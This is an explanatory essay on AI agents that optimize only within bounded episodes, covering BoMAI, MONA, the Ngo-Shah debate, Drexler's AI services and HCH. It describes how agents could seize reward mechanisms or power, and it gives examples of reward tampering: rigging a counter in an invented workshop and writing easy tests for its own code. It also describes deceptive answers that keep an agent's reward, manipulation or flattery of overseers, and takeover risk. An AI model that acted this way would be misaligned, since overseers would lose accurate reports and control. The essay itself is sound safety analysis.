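# Capability Costs of AI Agents That Optimize Only Within Bounded Episodes

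## What an episodic agent optimizes, and what it ignores

An episodic agent is an AI system that chooses actions to maximize its reward within a bounded period of interaction, called an episode, and gives no weight to anything that happens afterward. Some AI safety researchers favour such agents because an agent with an unlimited future would have a reason to acquire money, influence and control over its own hardware, whatever its task, since all of these would help it collect more reward later. It would also have a reason to seize the mechanism that issues the reward, if it could. Limiting the objective to a short episode, such as an afternoon's work, removes most of these reasons.

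Limiting an agent to bounded episodes may also remove much of what makes it useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, lists a limited planning horizon among the possible safeguards and warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of the long-term planning that many uses require. Some people think episodic agents cannot compete with agents that plan far ahead. Others think that many bounded tasks, suitably connected, can accomplish long-term work, but their critics reply that connecting the tasks brings back long-range planning and its dangers. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact idea of what an episodic agent maximizes.

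### Reward, return and horizon

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes an agent and an environment that interact in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent observes its situation and picks an action, then receives a new situation and a number called the reward. The designer uses the reward to specify the agent's goal. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end of the game.

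Almost every move in that game earns nothing, so the next reward is a poor guide to good play. The agent instead maximizes the return, which is some total of the rewards still to come. In the simplest case the return is a plain sum, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the final step. This works when the interaction falls naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Where it has no natural end, as with a robot that stays in service for years, the sum may be infinite, and the usual remedy is discounting:

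G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1). A reward of 10 that is ten steps ahead counts as about 3.9 when γ is 0.9 and about 0.02 when γ is 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent maximizes only the next reward, and the textbook's term for such an agent is "myopic".

If each action affected only the immediate reward, a myopic agent that maximized every reward separately would also maximize the total return. In general, though, taking the immediate reward can reduce access to later ones. Much of the argument over episodic agents is about how often actions in useful work affect only the immediate reward.

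The optimization horizon is how far ahead an action's consequences count in what the agent maximizes. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, whereas the end of an episode excludes all rewards after it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the return is bounded when episodes have a fixed length, so the discount factor γ can equal 1 and every reward before the limit counts in full. A single episode may contain thousands of steps, and the agent can plan across all of them. Strictly myopic optimization is the extreme case, which *MONA* (2025) identifies with γ = 0 or a horizon of one step. *MONA* combines it with approval rewards, which are given immediately for how useful an overseer expects an action to be later.

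Moving the boundary also changes what the agent does before reaching it. An agent close to its time limit may learn to take riskier actions with higher expected returns, since the episode will end before the later consequences arrive. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that can run out of resources. In one of its examples, the agent takes the risky action when the horizon is 100 steps but no longer does when it is 200. A person who wants the system to last beyond the agent's horizon can therefore prefer different actions from the agent, even if they agree on the reward for each step.

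### A sealed room with one door

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out an episodic agent in full mathematical detail. They call it Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, in the company of a human operator. The agent's actions are strings of text on a screen. The operator reads them, types a reply, and enters a reward between 0 and 1. (For simple tasks a program could issue the reward. The human is there to widen the range of tasks, since no one knows how to write a program that scores a research agenda, and the design does not count on the operator for safety.)

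The room has one door, and no information leaves while it is shut. An operator who wants to leave presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and sets the reward for every remaining step to 0. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit. The door locks again when an operator comes back in and starts the next episode.

The safety argument depends on the order of these events. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are already fixed, so no outside effect could have raised them. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no incentive to influence the outside world "unambitious". They assume that accurate models in which reward depends on the outside consequences of the current episode's actions need more memory than the true model does. Under this assumption, they show that BoMAI eventually plans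 only with models free of that dependence, with a probability that approaches one as the designers penalize memory more heavily.

What the agent learns has no such boundary. At the start of episode *i*, BoMAI takes the record of every earlier episode, finds the single most probable model of the world given that record, and picks the policy with the highest expected value of

r(i,0) + r(i,1) + … + r(i,m−1),

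where m is the number of steps in an episode. Every reward in the sum carries the index *i*. The evidence behind the expectation comes from the whole past. So learning carries over between episodes and the objective does not. In its five-hundredth episode BoMAI may well use some chemistry that it picked up in the third, but in the third episode it had no reason to pick up chemistry for the sake of the five-hundredth.

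This would give the agent little reason to explore, so the design adds a separate rule. In some episodes a second human, the mentor, chooses all the actions, and the probability of such an episode rises with the amount of information BoMAI expects to gain from it. BoMAI thus gathers knowledge for later use because its designers wrote this rule into the algorithm; the reward objective would not have produced that behavior.

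Physical effects also carry over. A textbook episode ends with a reset, so the next one starts independently of how the last one finished. BoMAI's episodes don't reset the world. The operator may leave the room, act on BoMAI's advice, and return, so the next episode can start in a world that earlier ones changed. BoMAI does not choose actions for their effects on later episodes, because its planning formula leaves out rewards from those episodes. This does not establish whether a neural network with short-sighted training would also reason short-sightedly.

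### What the capability theorem promises

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI is competent. Their Human-Level Intelligence theorem states that, with probability 1,

lim inf [V(BoMAI) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0 as the number of episodes grows,

where V is the expected reward within the episode. Put less formally, choose any margin you like, however small, and BoMAI will fall short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes.

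The proof relies on three facts. First, BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only finite information to gain, and the mentor's episodes become rare. Second, its predictions converge on the truth, both when it follows its own policy and when the mentor acts. Third, it always picks the policy that its model ranks highest. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the longer version of the paper, completes the proof by contradiction. If the mentor's policy were better by more than some margin infinitely often, the model would have to be wrong by at least half that margin, infinitely often, about one of the two policies, and the convergence results rule this out.

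All of this assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers from the start. To be sure of that, the hypotheses have to include something like every computable world, and the agent has to simulate them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no one could run such a program. The theorem does show that, in principle, an objective that stops at the end of the episode does not by itself prevent general competence within the episode. Cohen and colleagues suspect that BoMAI would in fact be vastly superhuman, because no human learns everything that can be learned from what humans observe. They suggest that, given enough data on cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor had no talent for the subject. They label this as speculation, and the theorem guarantees only parity with the mentor.

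This parity guarantees very little about long projects, because the mentor's score, like BoMAI's, covers only one episode in one room. If no human could design a bridge in one sitting, an agent that matches a human over one sitting need not be able to either. The theorem also evaluates both policies from the history that BoMAI's own run has produced. It therefore compares BoMAI with a mentor who takes over at the start of the current episode, not one who has been in charge from the beginning and has spent fifty episodes preparing for later ones. An agent that never prepares for later episodes can keep satisfying the theorem indefinitely.

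The other gap concerns answers that the operator cannot check. BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, but it has an incentive to be correct only so far as the operator can tell the difference. The researcher Wei Dai gave an example in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the post in which Cohen first presented the design. Someone describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, an operator who hears it will leave the room and the agent will get 0 for the rest of the episode, so the agent answers no. Cohen accepted that the design is restricted to tasks the operator can turn into a reward without leaving. This allows a request for an answer that sounds plausible, but not for the true answer to a hard question. Tasks with an automatic check, such as designing a protein that a machine in the box then synthesizes and measures,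 avoid this problem.

For the rest, Cohen proposed repeating episodes. A cancer researcher goes in to ask for a research proposal, then leaves to test it. If it fails, the same researcher goes back in, now harder to fool. After enough rounds, a proposal that still looks good to the researcher may well be good. Dai was unpersuaded by a related suggestion, that one episode could produce a plan and the next a critique of it. The critique is also optimized to sound good, so it needs its own critique, and the tree of arguments that humans have to search grows exponentially. Cohen agreed that the growth is exponential but expected operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning faster than good. The 2021 paper adds two variants that aim at correct answers within one episode. One puts two opposed agents in the room to debate in front of the operator, and the other rewards the agent according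 to how well the operator then predicts real events.

In the cancer researcher example, the research programme outlasts every episode. A human carries the long-term aim from one visit to the next, and BoMAI contributes one afternoon's work at a time.

### A workshop that runs for ten episodes

In an invented example, an agent runs a workshop for ten episodes. The workshop ordinarily makes 10 units per episode, and the agent's reward for each episode is the number of units a counter records. The agent may spend at most one episode on set-up, during which the workshop makes nothing. It can use that episode either to build a tool, which raises output to 15 units per episode, or to rig the counter, which then records 20 units per episode while real output stays at 10. Nothing resets between episodes, so either change lasts to the end.

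| Plan | Units recorded | Units really made |
|---|---|---|
| Always produce | 100 | 100 |
| Build the tool first, then produce for nine episodes | 135 | 135 |
| Rig the counter first, then produce for nine episodes | 180 | 90 |

If an agent's horizon covers all ten episodes and its reward is the counter, it rigs the counter. The owner gets 90 units, which is worse than if the agent had never thought ahead.

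In each of the ten episodes, a one-episode optimizer compares 10 units for producing now with 0 for either kind of set-up, and produces. It may know how to build the tool, since its knowledge carries over between episodes, but building it brings no reward within the current episode. The capability theorem would not reveal a problem, because a mentor who took over any one of these episodes could also record no more than 10 units. The owner gets 100 units and an accurate counter, but the bounded design reduces real output by 35 units compared with the best far-sighted plan, which builds the tool.

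Adjusting the horizon will not recover those units safely. Building the tool and rigging the counter each use up one episode of production, but rigging yields more recorded reward in every later episode, so any horizon long enough to make the tool worth building makes the fraud even more worthwhile. Discounting future reward less steeply has the same problem. In terms of recorded reward, the tool and the fraud are both early sacrifices for later gain, and the one-episode optimizer forgoes all such sacrifices.

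## The case that bounded agents cannot compete

The workshop owner can also get the tool built by leaving the agent's horizon at one episode and rewarding it, during the first episode, for building the tool, because the owner expects the tool to raise output later. This is an approval reward, and a one-episode optimizer will respond to it. But the owner has to know already that the tool is worth a lost episode of production, which an agent with a longer horizon could have found out by itself.

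The AI researcher Richard Ngo based a general objection on this point in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, which *MONA* cites as a contrary view. Ngo writes about agents that act in the world and learn only from the reward for their next step. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied to him in the discussion below the essay. They agreed that training an agent on short-term reward does not ensure that it thinks only about the short term, but disagreed about the drawbacks and benefits of such training.

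### Judging an email before the reply

Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can give it a reward of 0 for now, then reward or penalize the agent when a reply makes things clearer. The training algorithm then attributes part of that later reward or penalty to the decision to send the email, which is called credit assignment. Myopic training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so the supervisor has to score the email as soon as it is sent.

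Ngo thinks this is a severe handicap over a whole skilled task. The supervisor has to predict every mechanism that the agent should learn to use, and so has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more intelligent. Judging results requires much less intelligence. A speech is easier to judge after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft, and a startup idea is easier to judge once someone has tried it. Waiting for results can also be practical. Ngo expects most far-sighted training to happen in simulation, where playing out the consequences takes few resources, and supervisors could still reward a deployed agent for something it did a month ago.

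Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-run effects anyway, since no one can wait a hundred years to score an action. If the supervisor doesn't do it, the agent will, and its developers have no good reason to trust that it will select the actions they would call good. Ngo had already granted part of this, writing that feedback on plans that span years or decades has to rest on prediction under either method. So the handicap is greatest for work whose results arrive after minutes or months, too late for a one-step reward but early enough for ordinary training. A lot of paid work produces results on that timescale. Ngo also allows that his argument is weaker for agents that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories, and BoMAI in its sealed room is close to being such an agent.

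He said that myopic training would look more competitive to him if credit assignment over long periods turned out to be a major bottleneck. There is now some evidence that it is. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that do long tasks, treats credit assignment as the central technical problem in training them, because a single reward at the end of a run becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as the run gets longer. But researchers can work on the problem while still training on outcomes. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model cites certain turns as critical, and the training method compares those actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task before strengthening them. This beat the strongest existing methods on difficult search and research tasks, and no one had to judge an action before its result was known. Credit assignment over long periods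 is hard, but probably not hard enough to give myopic training the advantage.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo also argues that the choice between approval and reward makes less difference to safety than it appears to. Let M(s,a) be the approval that a supervisor gives to action *a* in situation *s*. A myopic agent picks the action with the highest M. Now define a reward

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′),

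where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions available there. The best long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the best value available next, so a far-sighted agent that learns from R will value each action at exactly M. The two agents prefer the same actions, and if planning far ahead helps one of them to choose well, it helps the other too.

The workshop shows how this works. Suppose that the owner can foresee real output perfectly and approves each opening action by the total number of units that will follow from it, assuming the best choices afterward. With γ = 1 and ten episodes to run, the figures are:

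| First action | Approval now | Best approval in the next episode | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tool | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| Produce | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| Rig the counter | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The last column shows how many units the workshop actually makes in the first episode. If an owner had enough foresight to give these approvals and could count real units, they could have trained a far-sighted agent on that count and ended up with the same workshop.

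Shah did not dispute the algebra, but he thought the conversion wasteful. Approval already solves the credit-assignment problem for the agent, and turning it back into reward makes the agent solve the problem again. Ngo agrees that myopic training would do better if the conversion were the only change. But he thinks far-sighted training does better when the supervisor notices that an earlier evaluation was wrong and uses later rewards to correct it.

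Ngo acknowledges that the equivalence also fails if the agent can influence its feedback. The workshop agent can, because it can rig the counter that records its reward. Ngo responds that basic precautions would make real training code hard to tamper with by accident, so an agent that tampered with it during training must already have wanted to, and shortening its horizon would come too late to help. He calls this argument very speculative. It also doesn't cover simpler tricks that need no access to the code, such as writing easy tests for one's own program, which a language model learned from ordinary training in *MONA*.

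### Which mistakes are worse

Shah's main defence of approval is that it is safer than reward when supervisors make mistakes. He argues that a small error in a reward can give an agent an incentive to do something catastrophic, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. An agent that plans ahead gains from seizing power under most simple rewards, but under approval it gains only if the supervisor thinks that seizing power is the right thing to do. Shah's example is a boat-racing agent that went around in circles because doing so increased its automated reward. A person judging each action would not have approved of this.

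Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the reward is the number of berries, the agent has reason to acquire all sorts of things that help it collect them. But if a supervisor approves of actions according to how many berries they will lead to, and predicts this correctly, the supervisor will approve of acquiring the same things. Shah said the supervisor would surely object once the agent tried to take over the world to get berries. Ngo answered that a supervisor who would notice this could also penalize it through the reward.

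Shah and Ngo still disagree about whether people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards. Shah thinks they are, partly because people mostly act on habits and heuristics and seldom work out consequences. Ngo thinks this holds for tasks where everyone knows what the agent should do. But when an agent has to find new strategies, Ngo thinks nobody knows the value of each action, so any useful approval would have to be a forecast of outcomes, and one might as well judge the outcomes themselves.

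Ngo seems to have the stronger argument about capability here, even if Shah is right about safety. Harmless approval is easy to give, but approval can replace a long horizon only if whoever gives it can also identify actions whose benefits are not yet visible.

### Move 37

The best-known example of such an action comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. David Silver of DeepMind recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, on the fifth line, "broke all of the conventions of Go". Google DeepMind's page on the program, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the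 right place for AlphaGo to win.

A human who scored each move in advance would have given AlphaGo's Move 37 a low score. *MONA* concedes that the move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to get with its method. Ngo makes a broader argument from AlphaGo. Its developers needed only a simple program that recognized a win, and he thinks that having to understand the advantages of each move first would have delayed the project by years or decades.

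How much Move 37 counts against bounded agents depends on where the boundary lies. An agent whose episode covers a whole game of Go could learn to play the move from wins and losses without caring about anything after the game. AlphaGo also does not appear to have planned the move far ahead. The Go professional Fan Hui, whose commentary appears in *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, examined the data after the match and saw that a few turns earlier AlphaGo had not been considering the move. It found the move only when Lee played move 36. AlphaGo had a very good sense of which positions win, which it had sharpened by playing against itself and learning from the results. Move 37 is therefore strong evidence against approval by an overseer who understands less than the agent, but rather weak evidence against short episodes as such.

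The reward in Go also has no errors, because the rules determine who wins. When the reward may be wrong, an action that the overseer doesn't understand could be a valuable discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and *MONA* warns that humans cannot always tell which. Restricting an agent to actions that its overseer understands rules out both.

When Ngo asked how anyone could supervise an agent to a superhuman level at Go without valuing outcomes, Shah suggested making the overseer stronger. He pointed to iterated amplification, in which a human overseer uses AI assistance to break a hard evaluation into easier ones, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, so the judge and one of the systems together oversee the other. The agent could then surpass any unaided human while remaining weaker than its overseer, and it would still be worth training because the overseer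 is slow. It could even surprise everyone with a strategy, if the overseer would have come up with the same strategy given the chance.

If this works, Move 37 is within reach. Shah accepts that it has to work, because if an agent is more intelligent than its overseer, feedback would probably have to focus on how good the consequences are. Ngo thinks amplification is important research but sees no reason why an amplified overseer should give approvals instead of rewards. They left the question open because it depends on how amplification would behave in practice.

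### Waiting before judging

Shah raised a compromise early in the exchange. The supervisor can let the agent finish a run, look at everything that happened, and only then score each action. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. The training algorithm is still myopic because it improves each action based on that action's own score, but the score now depends on outcomes, so the supervisor can wait for the reply before judging the email. Ngo agrees that this removes part of the competitive disadvantage.

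Judging an agent's actions only after the run also lets manipulation back in. Suppose the agent's first N actions together falsely persuade the supervisor that the resulting situation is wonderful. The supervisor approves all N in hindsight, and training reinforces them, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would with one large reward at the end. The fooled supervisor has assigned credit over time, even though the agent's algorithm does not. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over N actions should not let the agent take N actions before judging them. The rules in *MONA* accordingly forbid basing approval on an action's actual results. An overseer who watched the whole run and then repeated the calculations of ordinary training would reproduce ordinary training, with no safety benefit.

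Ngo argues that even an overseer who only predicts can be manipulated. Suppose an agent writes bestselling novels but may write only one paragraph at a time. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the planned book contains propaganda in favour of AI, a detailed enough forecast will contain it too, and may sway the overseer. A vaguer forecast would avoid this, but the overseer could not use it to approve plans that depend on detail, such as building a rocket, where the choice of nuts and bolts matters months later. Ngo concludes that supervision good enough to produce a competitive agent is probably good enough to transmit the manipulation.

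The comparison between rockets and propaganda is the weak step here. Ngo thinks that engineering generally tolerates less error than persuasion, so a forecast good enough for engineering would also be good enough for persuasion. But he does not rule out a forecast that is precise enough for engineering and still too coarse to manipulate anyone. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger also raised an exception: if training scores the agent by how closely it matches what the overseer would have done, no one evaluates the effects of its actions. Ngo called this reasonable but doubted that imitation would be competitive with other methods.

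### Why tools become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, reaches a similar conclusion in arguing against the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave every action to humans. Branwen first argues that human oversight limits speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the pace. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Branwen writes, victories increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

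The second argument is that a system can learn more from less data if it chooses its own data and experiments. Gripping takes a long series of finely adjusted movements, so a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip. An agent can instead try its best guess, learn from the failure and try a better one. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only through self-play. Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always turn itself into a tool by only answering questions.

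An episodic agent is not quite a tool in this sense, because it can act and experiment within its episode. The argument about speed applies fully to BoMAI, whose operator has to leave the room and carry out every plan. It applies less to an agent that learned from approval, which can work alone after training. The proof does not establish the size of the gap, and it would hold even if the two kinds of agent tied. It also assumes that the agent has a horizon long enough to make exploration worthwhile, which a one-episode optimizer lacks. BoMAI's designers gave it a separate rule for exploration, so at least some of the benefit of exploring does not require a long horizon.

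### Four claims to test

The competitiveness objection is easier to test in parts. An overseer with enough foresight or a good way of dividing up the work could make up for an agent's short horizon, so the objection holds only if neither does. It also depends on developers, who might accept a large loss of capability or refuse a small one.

1. A short horizon gives up a large amount of useful reward. To test this, researchers can train the same agent with different horizons and compare what it really achieves, as distinct from the reward it records.
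2. Overseers cannot recover the loss by approving of useful actions in advance. The relevant comparison is between agents that learn from approval and agents that learn from outcomes, on a measure that neither kind saw in training.
3. Long work does not divide into short episodes with results that someone can check. Here one would give the same project to a chain of episodes and to a single far-sighted agent.
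4. Developers will not accept whatever cost remains. The evidence for this has to come from what they build and deploy when a less far-sighted system is safer but also less useful.

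## The case that bounded services can do long-horizon work together

Much long-term work already happens in short pieces. A company that builds a factory hires surveyors, architects, electricians and inspectors, and most of them finish their part and get paid, with no stake in what the factory earns ten years later. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that very capable AI could work the same way, under a model he calls comprehensive AI services. If he is right, systems with short horizons can complete long projects together.

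### What a service does

In Drexler's model, a service is an AI system that performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program, with limits on the result, the resources and the time. His standard example is a translation system, which takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. More knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering would improve its translations, and that knowledge could be superhuman. But the system has no use for money or influence, because neither would improve its translation of the text it was given.

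Drexler bases this on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goals can be. Drexler points out that the thesis allows a highly intelligent system to have a small goal, though people usually cite it as a warning that such a system might have a terrible one.

Services can also call on other services, including some that develop new ones. When a client needs something that no existing service does, a development service builds and tests a system for it. The collection can therefore come to do any task, even if no single service can, which is why Drexler calls it comprehensive.

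This arrangement separates learning from acting. A self-driving car manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it out, so a car does not need to experiment during today's trip to drive better next year. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need. BoMAI also learned from earlier episodes, but Drexler makes improvement a separate job with its own deadline and budget.

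### Planning, choosing, executing and reviewing

A long project also needs someone to decide what happens next. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, Drexler divides this work the way large institutions do. Competing AI systems propose plans and criticize one another's. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI. Specialized systems carry out the parts, each with a set scope and budget, while others monitor the results and report what needs to change.

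The ten-episode workshop could run on these lines:

| Role | Task | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Propose ways to run the workshop, with forecasts | How good the proposal looks now to the owner and to critics |
| Choosing | Pick a plan | The owner does this and needs no reward |
| Executing | Build the tool in the first episode, then make units | Whether the tool passes inspection; units made in the current episode |
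| Reviewing | Compare output with the forecast and inspect the counter | Faults found in the current episode |

The builder makes the tool because its reward depends on an inspection the same day. The producers then make 15 units in each of the other nine episodes, so the owner gets 135 units, the same as under the best far-sighted plan. The planner has to look ten episodes ahead to write its forecast, but its reward does not depend on what happens in those episodes. Only the owner wants the 135 units. The owner no longer has to think of the tool, only to recognize it as a good idea when the planner proposes it.

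Drexler's larger example is engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns requests into informal descriptions, and another turns the descriptions into technical specifications. The core of the system then repeatedly generates a candidate design, simulates it, and scores it against the objectives and constraints. Useful designs go into a shared library so later projects can build on them. Designs that pass screening go into use, and developers use the experience to improve the system. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world.

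Drexler treats medical research similarly. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give that task to a single system. Cancer research consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, reviewing proposals and allocating money, and the law already requires human oversight of much of it.

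His main evidence that such divisions scale up is that human organizations have sent spacecraft to the Moon, although no one person understood everything involved. But many of the people on those missions wanted them to succeed, and someone who wants a project to succeed will report a fault outside their own job. A service with a bounded reward has no such reason to report it. Somebody has to foresee the need for a service that looks for such faults, so the planners and reviewers have to be more thorough than their human counterparts.

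Having people make the choices also takes time, which was Branwen's first argument against tool AIs. Drexler accepts that argument in the cases of missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks strategy is different because plans take a long time to carry out, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People can also take their time choosing a plan that calls for a fast response. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and the strategy still provides for an immediate counterstrike.

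A planner could also manipulate the person who chooses. Suppose an honest plan would be worth 100 if the client followed it, but the client would follow it only half the time. A flattering plan would be worth 80, and the client would follow it 90% of the time. If rejected plans are worth nothing, an adviser that maximizes results expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 from the honest plan and 0.9 × 80 = 72 from the flattering one. Drexler would instead score each plan by what it would achieve if the client followed it, so the honest plan scores higher and persuasiveness doesn't affect the score. In principle, this removes the incentive to manipulate, but someone still has to estimate both values before either plan has been tried. Drexler also warns that developers who compete for customers may end up selling the flattering adviser.

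### Whether separate services can keep up

Ngo's main objection in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He thinks many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. For example, writing the post required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, revise it as he went, and draw on much else that he knew. He does not see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. A system could learn its own internal divisions, and would probably perform better for it, but then people might not know what each part was doing, and Drexler's model requires each service to have a known task. Ngo also suspects that whatever coordinates the services would need very long episodes, which would make it a far-sighted agent itself.

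Drexler's later essay on what he calls open agencies answers part of this objection. He stresses that dividing the labor does not mean dividing the competence, since large and very capable models could fill every role. One such model could read Drexler's report, understand it and write Ngo's post, all within a single bounded task. The objection is stronger for understanding that builds up over years and that nobody can fully write down for the next service. Drexler also accepts that a single agent may be best at board games and driving, which need fast decisions. He recommends open agencies for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

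Shah had a related doubt. If researchers found one learning algorithm that could learn anything, he expected somebody to build a general agent with it, because the agent could bring economic benefits that services had not captured. Another reader of Drexler's report suggested that every service could use such an algorithm without becoming more like an agent. Shah mostly agreed, but he was predicting what people would want to build.

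Shah thinks a single system trained on a whole task will outperform a structured set of parts once it has enough data, computing power and capacity, at least on situations like those in its training. He expects structured systems to handle the hardest tasks at any given time, then lose those tasks to single systems and move on to harder ones. Drexler replied that general ability covers many unrelated tasks, so there is no single whole to train on. He also thinks separate training can make a skill more robust. For example, a system that learned about people only from driving might not be ready for a child chasing a ball, because children rarely do this on roads but often do it on playgrounds.

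Large language models have since weakened Drexler's side of this argument. A single model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and he has acknowledged that this undercuts, though not decisively, his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He has also said that people will probably build such agents. But the same models support his view that general ability does not require a long horizon, because developers routinely give a general model one narrow task at a time. Shah's prediction about incentives could still come true if a longer horizon makes the same model more profitable.

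### A tree of short answers

In the mid-2010s, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as another way to get long-term reasoning from short tasks. They work on the same principle as the approval rewards in *MONA*. Such an agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length, so if the overseer cares about the next ten years, the agent's actions will reflect that.

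An agent of this kind can be only as far-sighted as its overseer, so Christiano also looked for a way to make the overseer wiser. He described an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a limited time, such as an hour, to answer a question. The person can send smaller questions to perfect simulations of themselves, each of which has the same time limit and can send out still smaller questions.

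Suppose the question is whether a city should build a bridge at a certain spot. The person at the top might ask how much traffic the bridge would carry, what the riverbed can support, and what the city can afford. The copy that gets the riverbed question might ask about soil samples and types of pier. Each copy combines the answers it receives and passes its own answer up.

Such a tree grows very quickly. If everyone asks ten questions and there are five levels below the top, the tree contains

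1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,111

people. At 2,000 working hours a year, they put in more than 55 years of work between them, though nobody works for longer than an hour. No one could run this tree with real people. Iterated amplification tries to approximate it by training a model to imitate a person who has help from the current model. The developers then give the person the improved model and repeat the process, so each round stands in for a deeper tree.

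The person at the top sees very little of the reasoning. The method therefore works only if hard questions divide into pieces that someone can answer in an hour, and if the short answers contain everything the next person up needs to know. Ngo thinks his objection to Drexler probably applies here too, but less strongly. People have to be able to do the smallest subtasks, but they don't have to understand all the layers in between.

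### A billion dollars in a year

HCH makes the overseer wiser by adding much more thought. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how much an ordinary person could achieve without that added thought. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. They have an AI capable enough to work out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward for the steps it is proposing now and is not powerful enough to seize control of that reward.

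The AI proposes steps, the person rewards them according to how good they seem, and the process continues as events unfold. If the person can reliably recognize good steps, the AI gets the most reward by proposing steps that actually lead toward a billion dollars. It has to think about the whole year to find them, but its reward doesn't depend on how the year turns out. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short horizon.

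Carlsmith agrees that an AI able to steer events toward such an unlikely result applies some long-term optimization, but only of the kind that the person's judgments reward. This limits the usual dangers of pursuing a long-term goal, because the AI gets no reward for proposing a plan that the person can tell involves fraud or a grab for power. He thinks short-horizon systems could do much of the research needed for AI safety in the same way, for example by finding bugs in code, running short experiments and writing papers under supervision.

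This whole argument works only if checking a step is easier than thinking of it. If it isn't, the person in the example is no better off than the overseer who gave Move 37 a low score.

### Where checking fails

In some fields the premise is plainly true. Factoring a very large number can take a great deal of computation, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Drexler expects AI to write software along with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A simple program can check the proof, but a person still has to judge whether the specification itself is right.

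A business plan comes with no such test, so the person has to predict what will happen. If good plans are rare, even a checker that rarely errs can accept more bad plans than good ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 plausible plans would work, and a checker accepts 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It accepts 9 good plans and about 20 bad ones, so an accepted plan has less than a one-in-three chance of working. This assumes the AI proposes plans at random. An AI that has learned what the checker accepts will propose whichever plan is easiest to make convincing, which may well be one of the 20 bad ones.

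Carlsmith points out that if an AI can persuade people to reward plans that won't work, those people get plans that look good and fail, rather than plans optimized for an AI takeover. This is reassuring about safety but not about capability, because someone who wants a plan to make a billion dollars in a year still doesn't get one that works.

The value of one step can also depend on later steps. Hiring fifty salespeople in March makes sense if the product will be ready in April, so the checker has to judge the rest of the plan too, as with the first paragraph of Ngo's novel. Checking that the plan is legal and ethical is harder still, because the checker has to confirm that nothing in it will cause serious harm. The profits will show within a year, but a harm such as poisoned drinking water, one of Carlsmith's examples, might not show for decades.

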